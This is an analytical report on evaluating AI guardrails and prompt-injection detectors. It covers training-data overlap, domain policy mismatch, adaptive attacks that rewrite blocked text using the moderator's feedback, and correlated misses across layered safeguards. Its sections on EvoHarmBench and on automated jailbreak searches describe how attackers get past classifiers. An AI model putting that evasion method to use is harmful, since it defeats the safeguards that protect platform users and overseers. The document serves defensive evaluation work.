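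| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard really did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its detection rate hardly changed. It missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets, and the apparent fall came from the shortage of harmless prompts in the new one. (These estimates use Young's stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, which fit the accuracies. The paper's breakdown by source adds up to 100 more.)

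Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as a model that may generalise better, because its accuracy fell least. That is a weak reason to choose it, because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and often failed to give a verdict. In 11% of its responses it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes producing the harmful material it was supposed to detect.

Even for Qwen3Guard, the fall doesn't prove that the developers trained on the public prompts. Young acknowledges that it could come from a change in the kind of prompt rather than memorisation. The new prompts were subtler. Many presented a harmful aim as business or research, and the models together let through 87% of the business ones. In one of Young's examples, somebody who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the vendor database. This might be attempted fraud, but a real supplier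 could send the same message, so a model that lets it through hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### Looking for training overlap

The direct way to check for overlap is to search the training data. Liu (2026) did this in *Passing the Test You Trained On* for two of fifteen injection detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, whose developers had published enough information.

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, an earlier comparison by the AI company Mozilla.ai, reports that PIGuard was the only detector to perform consistently well on emails and tables from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

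Liu then tested the detectors on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate agents doing office work, banking and customer service. The first three columns show the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows the share of harmless tool results in AgentDojo that each detector flagged at its default threshold.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless results flagged |
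|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 30% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 30% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and close to the worst on AgentDojo. At the default threshold, its false alarms would have interrupted 60% of the AgentDojo tasks. One harmless result it flagged was a message saying a password had been updated. PIGuard's developers also created NotInject, so they had worked on over-defence more than most. As in Shire and Kim's experiment, handling one kind of look-alike didn't prepare the detector for ordinary text in another format.

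Overlap between training data and a benchmark doesn't always raise a score. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, another benchmark, but as short prompts on their own. When Liu placed the attacks inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of the others. Horizon-Labs had no training text in common with the benchmarks in Liu's search, but its developers had trained it on text resembling what agents read, and it did best on both agent benchmarks.

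The search could find only exact copies, and most developers don't publish their training data, so a buyer can sometimes prove overlap but rarely rule it out. Testing on text from the buyer's own application avoids most of this problem.

### Different domains, different policies

Content moderation classifiers may have to apply an unfamiliar policy as well as judge unfamiliar text. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, such as company codes of conduct and the EU AI Act. For each rule, a language model wrote texts that broke it, then rewrote them as harmless texts on the same topic. A guardrail that reacts only to the topic will therefore flag the harmless texts too.

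Each cell below gives the share of harmful texts caught, then the share of harmless texts flagged. Kang and colleagues report the first directly. The second is a rough estimate from their F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts:

false positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall.

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53%, 12% | 33%, 11% | 37%, 31% | 80%, 19% |
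| Llama Guard 4 | 61%, 47% | 66%, 67% | 29%, 20% | 76%, 6% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86%, 4% | 74%, 11% | 55%, 17% | 90%, 22% |

Llama Guard 4 worked well on cybersecurity texts, but on legal texts it flagged about as many harmless texts as harmful ones, which made its verdicts useless there. Granite Guardian did best in finance, but it flagged roughly 59% of harmless posts in online communities such as Reddit. This fits its tendency to flag altered safe prompts in the Joint Research Centre experiment. Because its false positive rate varies by domain, no single figure describes the model.

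Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance texts and under 2% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI's newer moderation model caught 47% of the cybersecurity texts but almost none of the code generation ones. As with the shoplifting request described earlier, these results mostly reflect differences in policy. Insider trading, for instance, fits none of Microsoft's four categories, but a bank still needs to know that the filter won't catch it.

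Updates don't improve every category either. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth, but the hate speech score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and fourth versions. A company mainly worried about hate speech should compare the versions' scores in that category before upgrading.

### What a comparable score must state

Two detectors' scores are comparable only if they come from the same test under the same rules. According to Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the company's software ranks two scores together only if their dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software all match. Each score includes a record of how the tester obtained it, and a missing score appears as a dash to distinguish it from zero.

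The documentation gives an example record for Deepset's injection detector, which has an F1 score of 0.91.

| What to state | Mozilla.ai's example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and version | Deepset's prompt-injection dataset, test portion | A later version may contain different texts or labels |
| Label mapping | Injection counts as positive | Another test might also count role-play or plainly harmful requests |
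| Metric and threshold | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | A threshold chosen to suit the test gives a higher score |
| Testing software | Result taken from the developer's own description of the model | Software may cut long texts or misread a verdict |
| Training overlap | Yes, Deepset trained on this dataset | The score may not carry over to other text |
| False positive rate | Not given | F1 alone doesn't show how many harmless texts the detector flags |

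Mozilla.ai's own comparison shows why the missing false positive rate matters. PIGuard's F1 score was higher on tables (0.91) than on emails (0.86) only because the table test contained twice as many attacks. Both tests used the same 11,248 harmless prompts, and the published precision and recall imply that PIGuard flagged about 26% of them each time. It caught a slightly smaller share of the attacks in tables, 94% against 96%, but its false alarms made up a smaller share of everything it flagged. Mozilla.ai described PIGuard as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through, which is hard to reconcile with blocking about a quarter of them.

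The harmless prompts in that comparison were requests to a chatbot, while the attacks were inside emails and tables. A detector could have told many of them apart by format alone. A record should therefore include the sources of both the harmless texts and the attacks.

A yes-or-no entry for training overlap is better than nothing, but it wouldn't distinguish PIGuard's training on complete BIPIA inputs from its training on short InjecAgent prompts. The record would be more useful if it also included how many test items were in the training data and in what form.

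## Tests that revise the text after each verdict

The benchmarks above test each text once, but someone whose post is blocked can reword it and try again. If a filter misses 5% of harmful texts and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with altered text, the same prompts kept getting through, so extra attempts added less than this formula predicts. But a person who learns from each verdict can also do better than the formula predicts.

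An adaptive evaluation imitates an attacker who revises the text after each verdict. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rates originally published for most of the defences were near zero, but in the adaptive tests most had rates above 90%. Four of the 12 were prompt-attack detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly found that the defences with the best results on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

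The Model Armor result is unusual because it concerns a named cloud product. Several of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, so they had little reason to make the product look bad. But their automated tester received the detector's verdict and its confidence score, which an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't see. The test also came before the detection model Google introduced in May 2026.

### How EvoHarmBench works

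*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed adaptive test of content moderation. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, collected 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had escaped the platform's moderation until a user reported it, so the texts were already disguised before the test. They cover five categories: advertising that draws customers off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. The researchers grouped similar posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 texts.

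In each of the test's twelve rounds, a language model rewrites the posts in a cluster, and the moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a written reason. The language model then checks whether each rewrite keeps the original's harmful meaning. It revises its general approach to the cluster and keeps the revision only if it scores better on the same posts.

As with one-off alterations, a moderator that passes a text with no harmful meaning left hasn't made a mistake. The study's measure, ASR@Readable, therefore counts a rewrite as successful only if it meets two conditions:

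success = 1 if b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.

Here b is 1 if the moderator passes the text, and c is a score from 0 to 1 for how recognisable the harmful meaning is. ASR@Readable is the share of all rewrites that succeed.

The second condition is fairly lenient. The comparing model rates each rewrite from 1 to 5, and a 3 is enough to pass. For advertisements, a 3 means the contact details are mostly intact but take substantial reasoning to recover. The model also sees the original text, which a real reader would not.

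### What twelve rounds did

The researchers tested seven language models that were among the strongest available. For comparison, they also submitted the original posts once without any rewriting.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success rate after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
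| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| **Average** | **38.4%** | **80.3%** |

A one-shot test can be badly misleading about a particular kind of post. In one cluster of gambling promotions, the moderators caught every original but missed an average of 86% after the rewriting. (The results for single clusters don't quite fit the category averages. The worst pornography cluster in the study's list has a success rate of 88%, below the category's average of 92%.)

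Only part of the rise from 38% to 80% is due to feedback, because the one-shot test involved no rewriting. Another experiment in the study helps separate the effect of rewriting from that of feedback. The researchers submitted rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini to the other two models, and 52% succeeded on average. For the same three moderators, the average was 35% for original posts and 73% for rewrites developed against the moderator itself. So roughly 17 points of the rise from 35% to 73% came from disguises that also worked on other moderators, and 21 came from tuning the text to one moderator.

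The moderators' instructions also told them to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency can't explain the gap because the same instructions applied to both tests, but a rule that passes doubtful posts makes it easier to get a post through by rewriting it. Stricter instructions might have narrowed the gap, but the benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms they would have caused.

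Smaller models did worse. The average success rate was 91.2% across three small open models, each tested in its original form and after safety fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled posts from a moderation platform. The fine-tuning had little consistent effect:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

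Training might still help. The study's fine-tuning data were ordinary moderation examples, not rewrites from the loop, and Oblakov and colleagues found that examples of an alteration helped a model catch it. The study also concludes that one-shot tests understate the risk even more for small models, but it gives one-shot results only for the seven large ones.

### How far to trust the 80%

Human reviewers checked 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The automated check had counted 272 of them as successes, and the reviewers judged 228 of those still harmful, a precision of 83.8%. But they also judged 128 of the 166 rejected rewrites still harmful, which is 77%. The difference between 84% and 77% could easily be chance, so the check did little to separate rewrites that had kept their meaning from those that had lost it. (The counts are slightly inconsistent, since the researchers say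 they sampled only 260 rewrites that met the threshold.)

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound. The human labels don't support that. If the same precision held for the seven large models, the real successes among those counted would be

0.803 × 0.838 = 67% of all rewrites.

Some of the remaining 19.7% would also have been real successes. If all of them had passed the moderator and 77% were still harmful, they would add 15 points, for a total of 82%. The success rate by human judgement was therefore probably between 67% and 82%, and the reported figure is near the top of that range. Even 67% is far above the 38% in the one-shot test.

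The choice of rewriting model matters more. The main results used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it was less likely to refuse the work. They repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models:

| Model running the loop | Success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored lowest mainly because it refused, added warnings or wrote harmless text in 79% of cases. Its score of 12.3% is well below the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed before any rewriting. A company that tested its moderator with GPT-5.5 and reported only the final rate could make the moderator look three times as robust as a one-shot test would. The model that judged whether the rewrites kept their meaning also changed, so part of the range from 12% to 73% may reflect how strict each judge was.

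These figures don't estimate how well a cloud moderation product would perform. The moderators were LLM judges, meaning general-purpose models with a policy in their prompt, and the posts were in Chinese. Three of the five categories (advertising, gambling and fraud, and spam) don't fit any of Microsoft's four harm categories. A cloud classifier could do better or worse, and finding out would require running the loop against it.

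### What an adaptive evaluation should disclose

A success rate from an adaptive test means little without the number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that both score 100% in a ten-attempt test, although one complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. The paper proposes plotting the success rate against the amount of computation an attacker has used. In one of its tests, ten rounds of automated rewriting succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 97% to the largest, but reaching a 50% success rate took two and a half times as much computation for the largest. These tests attacked models without filters, though the same plot would work for a filter.

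Time is a more natural measure for human testers. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Testers eventually broke every system, so a plain success rate would have shown no progress. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) plots the hours each tester spends against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

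A tester learns much more from a written reason than from a block alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated search got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only yes-or-no verdicts, though it needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), two existing automated methods, also limited to yes-or-no verdicts, succeeded on 77% and 80% of 35 harmful requests when the classifier judged each query separately.

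| Study | Feedback | Attempts | How the study checked the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Verdict and written reason | Twelve rounds per cluster | Language model, plus human labels on a sample |
| Nasr and colleagues, automated tests of detectors | Verdict and confidence score | No artificial limit on computing | Researchers reviewed the successful attacks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Verdict | 660,000 to 800,000 queries | Rubric for technical detail in the model's answers |
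| Sabolić and colleagues | Verdict | Up to 9,600 or 250,000 queries per request, depending on the method | Harmful request left word for word |

The check in the last row is the most reliable because nobody has to judge whether the revised text kept its meaning. It doesn't suit a test like EvoHarmBench, which is about rewording.

When a study does rely on an automated judge, it should report the judge's errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 model responses. A classifier made for the task had a precision of 84% and found 97% of the harmful responses. Three general-purpose models found between 6% and 65%, so the same attack could appear weak or strong depending on the judge. Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. That removes false successes but doesn't restore the real ones the judge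 missed, which also requires dividing by recall:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

The correction works only if the human-labelled sample resembles the whole test. EvoHarmBench's sample doesn't, because the researchers drew equal numbers from above and below the threshold.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an automated judge flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, but human labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. The set leaves out the easy refusals that the first judge had correctly marked harmless, so the other judges would probably do better on a complete test. But an adaptive test submits many versions of each request and counts the attack as successful if any version succeeds, so a judge has many chances to record a false success.

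The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind, involve third parties and retest regularly. Like one-off tests, adaptive tests need to include harmless texts.

### What limits on retrying might change

The conditions in EvoHarmBench favor the rewriter, which receives a reason for every verdict, faces no penalty for failed attempts and works against a moderator that never changes. A platform can alter all three conditions, but there is little evidence on how much each change would help.

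Jian and colleagues didn't repeat their test without the written reasons, so the benefit of hiding them is unknown. The tests with yes-or-no verdicts show that hiding them isn't enough to stop an automated search with thousands of attempts. Hiding the reasons would also leave innocent users guessing why their posts were blocked. The 52% success rate of transferred rewrites suggests that an attacker can also practise on a different moderator.

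A rate limit would slow some attacks far more than others. At 100 submissions a day from one account, a search of 660,000 queries would take 18 years, while twelve rounds on a cluster of 25 posts would take three days. These times are calculated rather than measured, and an attacker with many accounts could go faster.

Account bans seem to hinder these attacks, but the evidence is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute ran its search on accounts exempt from bans and says that standard accounts would probably have been banned. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Neither study measured how much bans lower the success rate.

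Sabolić and colleagues tested monitoring across many queries with a defence that groups similar queries from all users and has a language model judge each group. The defence cut the success rates of the two attack methods from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, success rose to as much as 100%. The defence used no account information, so the study doesn't show how well grouping would work combined with account bans.

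A conversation monitor can fail even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm from turn to turn. It raised an alarm in 12% of conversations with a successful jailbreak and 15% of those without one.

Defenders can also revise their classifiers. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, which used ten months of real conversations with chatbots, retraining a detector weekly on its own labels cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining can therefore keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks, but an attacker could finish twelve rounds of automated rewriting long before the next weekly update.

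## Whether layers miss the same inputs

Instead of improving one classifier, a service can add another and hope that each catches what the other misses. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs. The joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that every layer misses, is the product of the two rates, or 1%, only if the misses are independent. This means that a harmful input that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If both layers miss exactly the same inputs, the extra layer adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

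### The formula for two layers

Give each harmful input a value M₁, which is 1 if layer 1 misses it and 0 if layer 1 catches it. Define M₂ in the same way for layer 2. The averages of these values are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J. The correlation of the misses is

ρ = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

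because a value that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

J = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two miss rates of 10%, this becomes J = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation of misses | Joint miss rate | Share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.70 | 7.3% | 27% |
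| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.43, adding layer 2 still halves the misses, which may well be worth paying for. But multiplying the two layers' miss rates would give a joint miss rate about five times too low.

A low correlation doesn't always mean the layers fail on different inputs. If one layer misses 1% of inputs and the other misses 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.10, even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is therefore a safer measure.

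### Rules and LLM judges on the same 560 actions

An agent with access to tools can delete a database with a single command, so some developers screen each action before the agent carries it out. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such screens on 560 harmful actions from three collections. One was a rule layer with 174 text patterns, and the other four were LLM judges, namely GPT-5.5 and one model each from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families.

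| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Putting these rates into the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rules and Opus.

Yang also converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each had the pair's typical miss rate, g:

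n = ln J / ln g, where g = √(p₁p₂).

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, which means the two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1, or about two independent layers. The 2.1 estimate depends on only seven actions and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 2.5, so it isn't evidence that the rules and Opus did better than independent layers would.

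The other pairs followed the same pattern. Two judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge for two of the collections, and pairing it with another judge was worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap outside safety. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the effective size of a sample then gives

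9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have made the same error. Kohli's panels decided by majority vote, while any layer in a stack of filters can block an input, but correlated errors limit both.

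The evidence that LLM judges share misses is thus fairly strong. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker, for several reasons.

Yang wrote the rules and used two of the three collections while developing them. The rules missed 6% of the harmful actions in each of those collections and 53% in the third. Combining such different collections can hide a correlation. If one collection is hard for the rules and another is hard for the judges, the layers' misses may look unrelated overall even if they overlap within each collection. Yang's results show some sign of this. The odds ratio for misses by the rules and Opus, where 1 means no association, was 0.86 in the combined data but 2.18 after adjusting for differences between collections. With so few joint misses, this association could still be due to chance. Yang's formal tests couldn't establish that the rules and judges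 were independent.

A test on another team's data was less encouraging. Of 558 risky scripts, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than the misses of two paired judges.

Yang's test also did not include an adaptive adversary. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. The joint miss rate of 1.3% comes from a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

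Yang's layers screened actions rather than prompts. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports prompt-attack detectors' miss rates by type of attack on 255 prompt injections. A DeBERTa encoder classifier missed none of the attacks in the "tool" category, while GPT-4o as a judge missed 21%, so none got past both. On hidden attacks, DeBERTa missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%. This supports combining different types of classifier, but the category rates don't show how many hidden attacks got past both. The attacks also weren't adapted to the detectors.

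### Why a layer's own miss rate doesn't predict what it adds

A layer adds protection to a stack only if it catches inputs that the other layers miss. Yang's results show that this may have little to do with the layer's overall accuracy. Each layer could block an action, allow it or refer it to a person for review. The figures above for the 560 actions count a referral as a catch, while those for the 558 scripts count it as a miss. The table below also counts it as a miss, because a referral stops nothing unless somebody acts on it. The table starts with the 32 actions that all three Anthropic judges missed.

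| Layer added to the three judges | Its own miss rate | Actions that still got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 19 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 4 |
| Rules with extra patterns for cloud services | 11.1% | 4 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 30 |

On its own, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the rules, but it caught fewer than half as many of the judges' misses. The extra cloud patterns lowered the rules' miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack. In the third collection, where these patterns had most of their effect, all four judges had already caught every action the patterns caught. The separate list was nearly useless by itself, but it caught two actions that all three judges had missed.

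A buyer who compared only the layers' own miss rates would have chosen GPT-5.5 over the rules and paid for the cloud patterns. But accuracy still matters. The separate list added little because it caught very little. In the third collection, a layer that missed 53% of actions, paired with a judge, would let through about half of what the judge missed if their misses were independent.

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, far more than any other layer. If referrals count as catches, its miss rate falls from 9.8% to 1.4%, which makes it look like the best judge by a wide margin. Counted this way, 26 actions are missed by all three Anthropic judges. Adding GPT-5.5 reduces that number to 5, while adding the rules instead reduces it to 4.

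Yang lists five conclusions that depended on whether referrals counted as catches or misses, and counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, the apparent benefit of pairing it with another company's judge roughly halved when referrals counted as misses. Neither method is correct for every service. A bank with staff reviewing actions around the clock can reasonably count a referral as a catch if the reviewers make the right decision, but the operator of an unattended agent that proceeds despite the referral can't. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so couldn't show how many referred actions they would have stopped.

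The overlap between judges' misses varied less than their individual miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with an earlier version of Sonnet, Sonnet missed 21 actions instead of 95, again counting referrals as catches. Pairs of judges were still equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.7 independent layers.

### Shared difficulty as a cause of correlation

Two layers can miss the same inputs even if neither has copied the other's weaknesses. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 harmful texts are blunt and 200 are subtle. Each layer catches every blunt text and has a 50% chance of missing each subtle one, independently of the other layer. Each layer misses about 100 texts, or 10%. About 50 texts, or 5%, get past both layers, which is five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, almost the same as for Haiku and Opus.

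Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write several versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input x has a difficulty, θ(x), equal to the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two programs fail independently on any given input and have the same average failure rate p, their joint failure rate is

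J = p² + the variance of θ(x).

In the example above, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. It equals p² only if every input is equally difficult. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability but no agreement on how much.

The cause of shared misses doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it affects what might lower it. If two judges miss the same texts because of a flaw in their common training data, retraining one of them could help. If subtle texts are simply harder for any LLM to judge, replacing one LLM judge with another will do little, and the service needs a layer that fails on different texts.

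Yang tried to separate these causes by scoring each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap beyond what independence would predict. The estimate was lower when the rule layer helped set the difficulty scores, because its misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the type of classifier, so no single share is correct.

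In Kohli's main dataset, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and the questions that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that models get wrong, so the 7% figure may understate the effect of difficulty.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive adversary

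Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured correlated failures while an adversary adapted to the defences. They used 100 harmful requests and two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B. The seven safeguards were:

- a guard model
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity
- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
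- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority response

Two automated search methods, here called Search A and Search B, looked for prompts that could get past the layers. An attack succeeded only if the model gave a harmful answer, so the model's own refusals counted as protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

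| Quantity | Prompts used | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | A separate prompt adapted to each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same requests past both safeguards? |
| Shared misses | The same prompt for both safeguards | Do both safeguards fail on the same input? |
| Success against the whole stack | A prompt adapted to all the safeguards together | How often does an attacker get past everything? |

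In the formula above, ρ corresponds only to shared misses, where the same prompt gets past both safeguards. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable on a request even though each would block the prompt that defeated the other.

Search A on Vicuna gave no clear evidence that any two safeguards shared weaknesses beyond those of the unprotected model. Repeated runs against the unprotected model had correlations of 0.56 to 0.66 with each other, averaging 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Five of these pairs exceeded the 0.62 average, but by at most 0.026, which is within the range for repeated runs. Pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything and left few successes to compare.

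Differences in how easily Vicuna answered each request accounted for 71% or 83% of the average correlation among the other pairs, depending on the method of calculation. The method that gave 71% for Vicuna gave 34% for Llama 2. Shared difficulty could therefore explain much of the correlation without common flaws in the safeguards, but how much it explains varies with the model behind them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran 800 prompts from the searches through every safeguard. On Vicuna, one of the statistical filters and one of the probes had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed on the model's own answers, as two disabled filters would. The researchers recommend always running the same prompts through the unprotected model too, which exposes this problem.

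On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The results with the probe had a correlation of 0.97 with the results without any safeguard.

**Success against the whole stack.** The six safeguards other than the guard model let Search A succeed on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Counting the requests that had got past every safeguard in separate tests would have predicted 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between safeguards, but much of it may be randomness in the search. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only

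0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%.

That drop of seven points would occur even without safeguards. For example, neither of the two probes blocked any of Search A's final prompts on Vicuna, yet the success rate predicted from the separate tests was 67% for the pair, compared with a measured rate of 75%. Running the attack against the complete stack avoids this error.

The guard model provided most of the protection against Search A, but that result didn't carry over to Search B:

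| Attack success on Vicuna | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Search B did worse than Search A against the unprotected model, probably because it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, but it got past the guard model six times as often. Search B's failure rate against the guard was 81%, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, but it was already 78% with no safeguard, so the guard may have made little difference. A correlation or joint miss rate measured under one search therefore may not hold under another.

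Neither this study nor Yang's tested a commercial prompt filter. Their results are a reason to measure how often, say, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and a guard model miss the same inputs, but they don't provide an estimate.

### How false alarms add up

Most stacks block an input if any layer flags it, so each new layer can add false alarms. For two layers with false positive rates f₁ and f₂, the combined rate is

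f₁ + f₂ − the share of harmless inputs that both flag.

Two layers that each flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag between 1% and 2% of them. Seven such layers would flag 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8% if their errors were independent. The combined false-positive rate is lower when layers flag the same harmless inputs, whereas the combined miss rate is higher when they miss the same harmful ones.

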